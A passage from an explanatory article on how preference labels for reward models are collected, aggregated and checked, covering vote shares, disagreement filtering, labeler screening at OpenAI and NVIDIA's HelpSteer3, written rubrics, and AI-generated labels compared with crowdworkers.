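In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared majority labels with vote shares, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench when the training data came from MultiPref (75.9% vs. 71.7%), but vote shares gave higher accuracy when it came from HelpSteer3 (79.4% vs. 77.7%). Majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. When the researchers used the MultiPref reward models in reinforcement learning, the language model trained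 with majority labels soon got worse, as scored by a separate reward model.

Vote shares still can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing tastes, because each answer has only one score. Fang and colleagues therefore had the reward model predict an average reward *r* and a spread *s* for each answer:

P(A beats B) = Φ((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>²))

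Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine the averages and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The researchers solved this by adding rough labels that placed each answer below, between or above two quality thresholds. With these labels, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose as high as 82.1%. But the labels came from other AI models, and the simpler reward models didn't get them, so the extra labels may explain much of the gain.

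The average and spread of a set of ratings can also hide how the raters disagree. Ratings of 2, 2, 4 and 4 have the same average and spread as one 1, six 3s and one 5, but only the first set suggests that the raters split into two groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same answer often form such clusters, and proposes a reward model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings.

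In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead trained small sets of reward models whose weighted votes should match people's votes. If 70% of people prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The researchers fitted the first model to the vote shares and each later model to the remaining error. One of their four datasets came from OpenAI's Reddit summaries and had 3,217 pairs, with an average of 7.6 labelers per pair, 84% of whom agreed with the majority.

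On all four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model could. The comparison counted only which answer a model scored higher, so a single model that correctly predicted a 70% chance of a vote for A was treated as giving A all the votes. This is reasonable if the system will always produce the highest-scoring answer, but it understates what one Bradley-Terry model can represent.

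The models trained on Reddit summaries ranked texts more similarly than those trained on the other datasets. This may mean that tastes in summaries differ less than tastes in chatbot answers, but the summary dataset was also the smallest.

The sets do not show which groups of readers exist. Suppose half of readers prefer detailed summaries and half prefer brief ones, and they also split evenly between formal and casual ones. The readers who prefer detail might all prefer formal summaries, or they might all prefer casual ones. If each comparison varies only one quality, the vote shares are the same in both cases. Knowing who cast each vote would distinguish these cases, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few public datasets both have several judgments per pair and keep each person's labels.

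### Filtering disagreement or keeping it

The best argument for filtering is that labels on divided comparisons can be close to random. Gooding and Mansoor give two examples from OpenAI's Reddit data. In one, all 22 labelers chose the same summary. In the other, they split 11 to 11, so the winner recorded in the training data is arbitrary. Near-random labels would explain why their low-agreement set produced the least accurate reward model.

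However, Gooding and Mansoor's mixed set, which covered the whole range of agreement, produced an even better reward model than the high-agreement set. They tested the reward models, which all had 13 billion parameters, on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. This test favored training sets with a similar mix of easy and difficult cases, but a summarizer will also produce both kinds. When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, its ROUGE scores were highest with the mixed set and lowest with the low-agreement set, although ROUGE is a weak measure of quality.

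The experiment is less clear about how filtering changes the qualities that a reward model detects. The model trained on the mixed set was poor at detecting factual inconsistency, with a correlation of 0.35 with the experts' ratings in SummEval. The model trained on the random sample reached 0.69, even though Gooding and Mansoor describe that sample's range of agreement as close to the mixed set's. Agreement therefore probably doesn't explain such a large difference, and chance may account for much of the mixed set's low figure.

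Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, make a stronger case for keeping disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, with about three people per answer. They then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, and handled disagreement in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Change in the models' toxicity score |
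|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

People disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was probably much smaller than the others, which may explain its poor result. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the average worked much better than the first person's rating even though both provide one label per answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, so the experiment shows that keeping disagreement made the training more effective, but it doesn't show that the models represented minority views better.

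Removing labelers instead of individual comparisons also has problems. OpenAI found in 2020 that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with its researchers did not improve the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in a set of judgments about harmful content, labelers' inconsistency varied gradually, with no gap between good and bad labelers. Any cutoff would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and a cutoff based on agreement would keep any mistake most labelers share.

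Developers also can't judge a filter by whether it changes the ranking of whole systems, because a reward model learns from individual pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual pairs in MultiPref, even though their votes put six language models in the same order.

The evidence favors removing labels for signs of error, such as wrong answers to questions about checkable facts, rather than for disagreement alone. When people who have read the source still disagree, keeping their separate votes preserves information that a majority label would lose. For example, an 11-to-11 split shows that readers are divided, even though it doesn't settle which summary is better.

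## Who supplies and checks preference labels now

After its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI went on choosing labelers who agreed with its researchers. It did so on a wider range of tasks for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes. Only about 4% of the customers' prompts asked for summaries. The rest asked for stories, answers, ideas and much else, and some touched on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI also wanted labelers who could recognize harmful text. Applicants went through four tests:

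1. They flagged sensitive material in prompts and outputs, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify offensive speech. For legal reasons OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to put together a team with broad knowledge.

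The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but they made the final choice of labelers subjectively. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and kept the team small to stay in close contact with it. A labeler ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons.

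### What the held-out labelers could show

A reward model trained on 40 people's choices might learn those people's quirks. To check for this, the researchers also had the outputs judged by an unscreened group that had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the original labelers did. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The gap is small, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared.

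However, the fifth group had passed the same screening as the other four. The held-out labelers had not passed this screening, but they came from the same vendors and did the same kind of paid work. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy, since labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. People who agree about such a large difference may still disagree about two good answers.

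Neither check could detect a bias that came from the instructions. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the model hedged so much partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Held-out labelers who followed the same instructions would have rewarded the same hedging.

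OpenAI acknowledged that it had aligned the model with a particular set of people, including the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who sent the prompts. OpenAI had chosen most of those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about three quarters were under 35.

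In the same year, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). It selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. The paper argues that the two companies used labelers for different purposes. OpenAI's labelers extended the researchers' own judgment to more cases, while Anthropic's supplied independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful. Low agreement with the researchers is therefore a fault in OpenAI's labelers but may be informative in Anthropic's.

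Later developers mostly wanted tighter control over labeling. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that Llama 3 reward models trained on Anthropic's data scored no higher than 60% on a set of difficult chatbot comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Llama 3 reward models trained on HelpSteer2, a more carefully checked collection from NVIDIA, scored above 80%. The labelers are only one possible reason for the gap, because Anthropic's data also contained answers from much weaker models.

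### HelpSteer3 and the three closest scores

NVIDIA bought the preference labels for its next collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), through two companies. The collection contains 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the labelers for general questions, science and programming, and Translated supplied those for languages other than English. Science labelers needed a relevant degree, programming labelers needed work experience as software engineers, and the others needed fluency in the language they worked in.

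Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine to check facts, but they could not use a language model. If anyone marked both answers as invalid, NVIDIA dropped the pair. For the remaining pairs, it kept the three scores closest to one another. It dropped the pair if those scores spanned more than two points and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs with a rounded average of zero stayed in the public data, but NVIDIA did not train its reward models on them.

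The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. This version of Cohen's kappa squares the distance between two scores, so a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement. NVIDIA calculated the figure after removing the outlying scores. The effect of doing so is visible in HelpSteer2-Preference, which used nearly the same procedure:

| Scores included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
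| All | 0.489 |
| The closest three, without pairs that spanned more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that averaged zero | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these figures that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. But removing outliers would raise agreement however the labelers scored. Among five people, at least three must choose the same side of the scale, and scores on the same side are at most two points apart, so every pair with five valid scores passes the test. If the scores are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, the dataset keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five people preferred the first.

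Even random scores would look reliable. If five people each picked one of the six scores at random, the closest three scores would have a weighted kappa of about 0.88. With three people per pair, only 28% of the pairs would pass, but those pairs would still have a kappa of 0.83.

NVIDIA's labelers were clearly not guessing, because guesses would have given HelpSteer2-Preference a raw kappa of about 0 instead of 0.489. But the 0.890 for HelpSteer3 is very weak evidence of how well its labelers agreed. The filter also hides real differences of opinion. Zhang and colleagues needed each person's judgment to measure how often people preferred different answers in HelpSteer2, and the same analysis of HelpSteer3's filtered scores would greatly underestimate disagreement.

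Tests with known answers are better evidence of the data's quality. The best conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, where the previous record was 70.1%. Part of this gain came from a newer starting model, which scored 77.3% when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference instead.

The vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's labelers mostly said that one answer was "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, or that the questions in other languages were easier.

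The resulting reward models also differed in how much they favored long answers. When both answers were concise, the model trained on the English data and the one trained on the other languages each picked the right answer about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model but only to 78% for the other. The languages, questions and labelers all differed, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the gap.

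### What other datasets disclose

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers from 2018 to 2025 report their annotation, lists several ways researchers handle disagreements: majority votes, votes weighted by reliability, a third annotator or an expert who settles disputes, discussion until everyone agrees, and keeping the whole distribution of answers. The right choice depends on the question. A third person can settle whether a summary says "weeks" where its source says "months", but only adds another preference on a matter of taste.

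*IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if an answer follows instructions, used 22 people who had or were studying for a bachelor's degree and had passed an exam. Two people judged each answer and a third made spot checks. The first two initially agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was 0.67, which implies that chance would have produced about 76% agreement. Two people then checked each preference, and the researchers kept only the pairs that both considered correct and unambiguous. This makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but it means the test doesn't measure how well models handle ambiguous cases.

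*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes its labelers more fully than most papers do. Its 46 contractors each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they judged, and earned $35 an hour. Three of them judged each comparison. A separate team handled recruitment and could exclude people for failing attention checks or for low agreement with others, but not because of how their answers affected the results. It excluded one person. The researchers report that including this person's 14 reviews would have changed their main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

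Few studies ask the same person to judge the same answers twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers, and the researchers discarded 151 of the original 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other problems. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 79%. But if people often contradict themselves, some of the disagreement between two labelers does not come from different standards. The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs for which people had called one answer "much better".

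The companies with the most widely used models reveal less. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, citing a job board and the websites of two labeling companies. These sources don't show how many people judge each answer, how often they agree, or how disagreements are handled. NVIDIA's paper describes its vendors' pay policies only in general terms.

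### Specialists and written rubrics

Companies hire specialists because other people can't see what is wrong with a difficult answer. A person who has never programmed may prefer code that doesn't run if it comes with a clear explanation. HelpSteer3 shows no sign that specialists also agree with each other more than other labelers do. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for the science labelers, 0.897 for the programmers and 0.896 for the people who judged general questions. But HelpSteer3 calculated these figures after removing outlying scores, so they would be close together even if the groups had agreed to very different degrees at first.

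HelpSteer3 is also a limited test of expertise, because its labelers had instructions to skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice, where a layperson's approval would be especially weak evidence.

Instructions can matter as much as qualifications. NVIDIA asked its software engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their judgments scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, a test in which only correctness counts, while a model trained only on the science labelers' judgments scored 66.7%. The gap amounts to five of the 42 questions and could be due to chance, but the researchers plausibly attribute it to the engineers following instructions to consider more than correctness.

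A written rubric makes the standard explicit by listing what a good answer to one particular question should contain and how much each item is worth, rather than just asking raters which answer is better. A rubric for the Harwick bridge item might give 2 points for the closure, 2 for its correct length, and 1 each for the starting date, the cause, the bus route and the cost. Summary A, which gets the length wrong, would earn 6 points, and the sparse but accurate Summary B would earn 3. If the rubric also deducts 2 points for a factual error, A wins by 4 to 3, but if it deducts 4, B wins by 3 to 2.

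Labelers who apply such a rubric should agree closely, as they do when they count content units. But the person who wrote the rubric has already decided how serious the error is. If several specialists each wrote a rubric for the same question, the differences would show how much they disagree about what matters.

Rubrics do not always improve judgments either. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment did worse with rubrics than with direct comparisons, although length may explain much of the gap. A rubric is most useful where specialists can say in advance what a correct answer must include, and less useful where quality depends on how the parts fit together.

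### Labels from language models

A language model can also do the labeling. The developer gives it the source, two summaries and a description of what makes a summary good, then asks which summary is better. Because a model can favor an answer for its position, a careful developer asks again with the order reversed and combines the results. In this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model's choices replace human labels in training a reward model, or train the summarizer directly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an influential early version from 2022, used a model to choose between pairs of answers in its second stage.

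*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that using a model to label preferences replaces the probability that a person would prefer one answer with the probability that the model would. This is harmless to the extent that the two probabilities match. Where they differ, more labels from the model only make the reward model better at predicting the labeling model's choices.

In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested training on AI preference labels for summarization in *RLAIF*. About 70% of the time, human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those from a model that had only learned from examples. A model trained on human labels did about as well, and when judges compared its summaries directly with those of the AI-label model, they liked both equally often. AI labels were about as useful as human ones by this measure, though the two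 models may still have made different mistakes. Lee and colleagues also still needed people to judge the results.

Some developers found AI labels better than cheap human ones. GPT-4 labeled two large preference datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues consider this an improvement on poorly checked human labels, but note that GPT-4 favors its own answers and those of similar models. They also knew of no evidence on how well a model playing the role of a specialist could replace a real one.

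Newer studies check AI labels in different ways, some without people. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a language model labeled 2,400 answers to legal questions, and three other models labeled them again. The four models agreed well about whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.77) but much less about whether it was faithful to its sources (0.38). Still, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same with the new labels, and only 1.2% were reversed, so the preferences depended little on which model produced the labels. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as crowdworkers may.

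*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) reports that people confirmed more than 98% of its automatic labels in a sample of 200 scenarios. The task was easy, because the checkers only had to decide whether each label correctly stated which of two competing values an option represented, not which option was better. They also saw the label before answering, which may have made them more likely to accept it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared the same pairs of answers as four models did, in random order and without knowing which system had written which answer. This is a fairer check, although three non-experts may miss errors in difficult answers.

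A developer can also use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels. Suppose a model picks the longer summary in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People then judge 400 of these pairs and pick the longer summary in 60% of them, while the model picked it in 72% of the same 400. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate that people would pick the longer summary in 58% of all 10,000 pairs. This corrects the average but not the individual labels, because it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Any bias in the people who judged the 400 pairs also carries over to the whole estimate.

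### Crowdworkers and GPT-4o on the same answers

The most detailed recent comparison of crowdworkers with a model labeler is *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025). It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant texts and writes an answer based on them, much like a summary of several sources. The researchers collected answers to 301 questions from freelance writers and from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 65 of the questions, 420 workers from Prolific compared answers in pairs. Five workers judged each pair on overall quality and on six separate qualities, such as coverage and ease of reading.

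At first the workers agreed little. The researchers then used MACE's estimates of competence to remove roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. They also set aside about 20% of the pairs, in which most of the seven questions had produced no clear majority. These are the average values of alpha:

| Judgments | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Comparisons by all workers | 0.19 |
| Comparisons without the lowest-scoring workers | 0.41 |
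| The same, without the undecided pairs | 0.48 |
| Ratings of single answers, without the lowest-scoring workers | 0.21 |

Gienapp and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing is reliable if researchers control for competence. Some of the increase was inevitable, because both steps removed disagreement. Three of the researchers judged 30 of the undecided pairs and agreed no more than the workers had, with an alpha of 0.03, so many of these pairs were probably too close to call. But nobody repeated this check on the pairs that the crowd had found easier, where a shared mistake would have gone unnoticed. The study also left out factual accuracy, because judging it would have required a close comparison with the documents. It therefore cannot show whether the workers would have caught an error like the one in Summary A.

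GPT-4o judged some of the same pairs in both orders. When the researchers asked about each quality separately, its judgments in the two orders agreed closely on five of the seven questions, with an alpha of 0.84 or higher. Yet its alpha with the crowd's combined judgments was between 0.00 and 0.16. Its answers to the seven questions were closely correlated, which suggests that they all reflected one general preference. The model cost less than half a cent per judgment, compared with about six cents for a crowdworker.

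This low agreement is surprising, because the crowd liked GPT-4o's writing. Each question had three answers by people and three by GPT-4o, and in the crowd's ranking for overall quality, the average GPT-4o answer beat 2.2 of the three human ones (73%). A judge who always preferred GPT-4o's answers to human ones, and chose at random between two answers by people or two by GPT-4o, would have matched the crowd on about 64% of pairs. That corresponds to an alpha of nearly 0.3, well above the 0.06 to 0.09 that GPT-4o reached as a judge of overall quality. GPT-4o therefore can't simply have been favoring its own work. Someone would have to read a sample of the disagreements to find out whether GPT-4o or the crowd had missed something.

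The result applies to one model from 2024, tested without examples in its prompt, and current models may do much better. It also conflicts with Zhang, Mille and colleagues' study, where the older GPT-4 matched experts far more closely than crowdworkers did. The two studies used different tasks and compared their models with different people. The choice of people alone can determine whether a model appears to agree with humans. For example, the LLM judge that Narayanan tested matched SummEval's experts but not its crowdworkers.

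A developer who replaces labelers with a model must still choose people to check the model against, and make sure that these people don't ask a chatbot for their answers.
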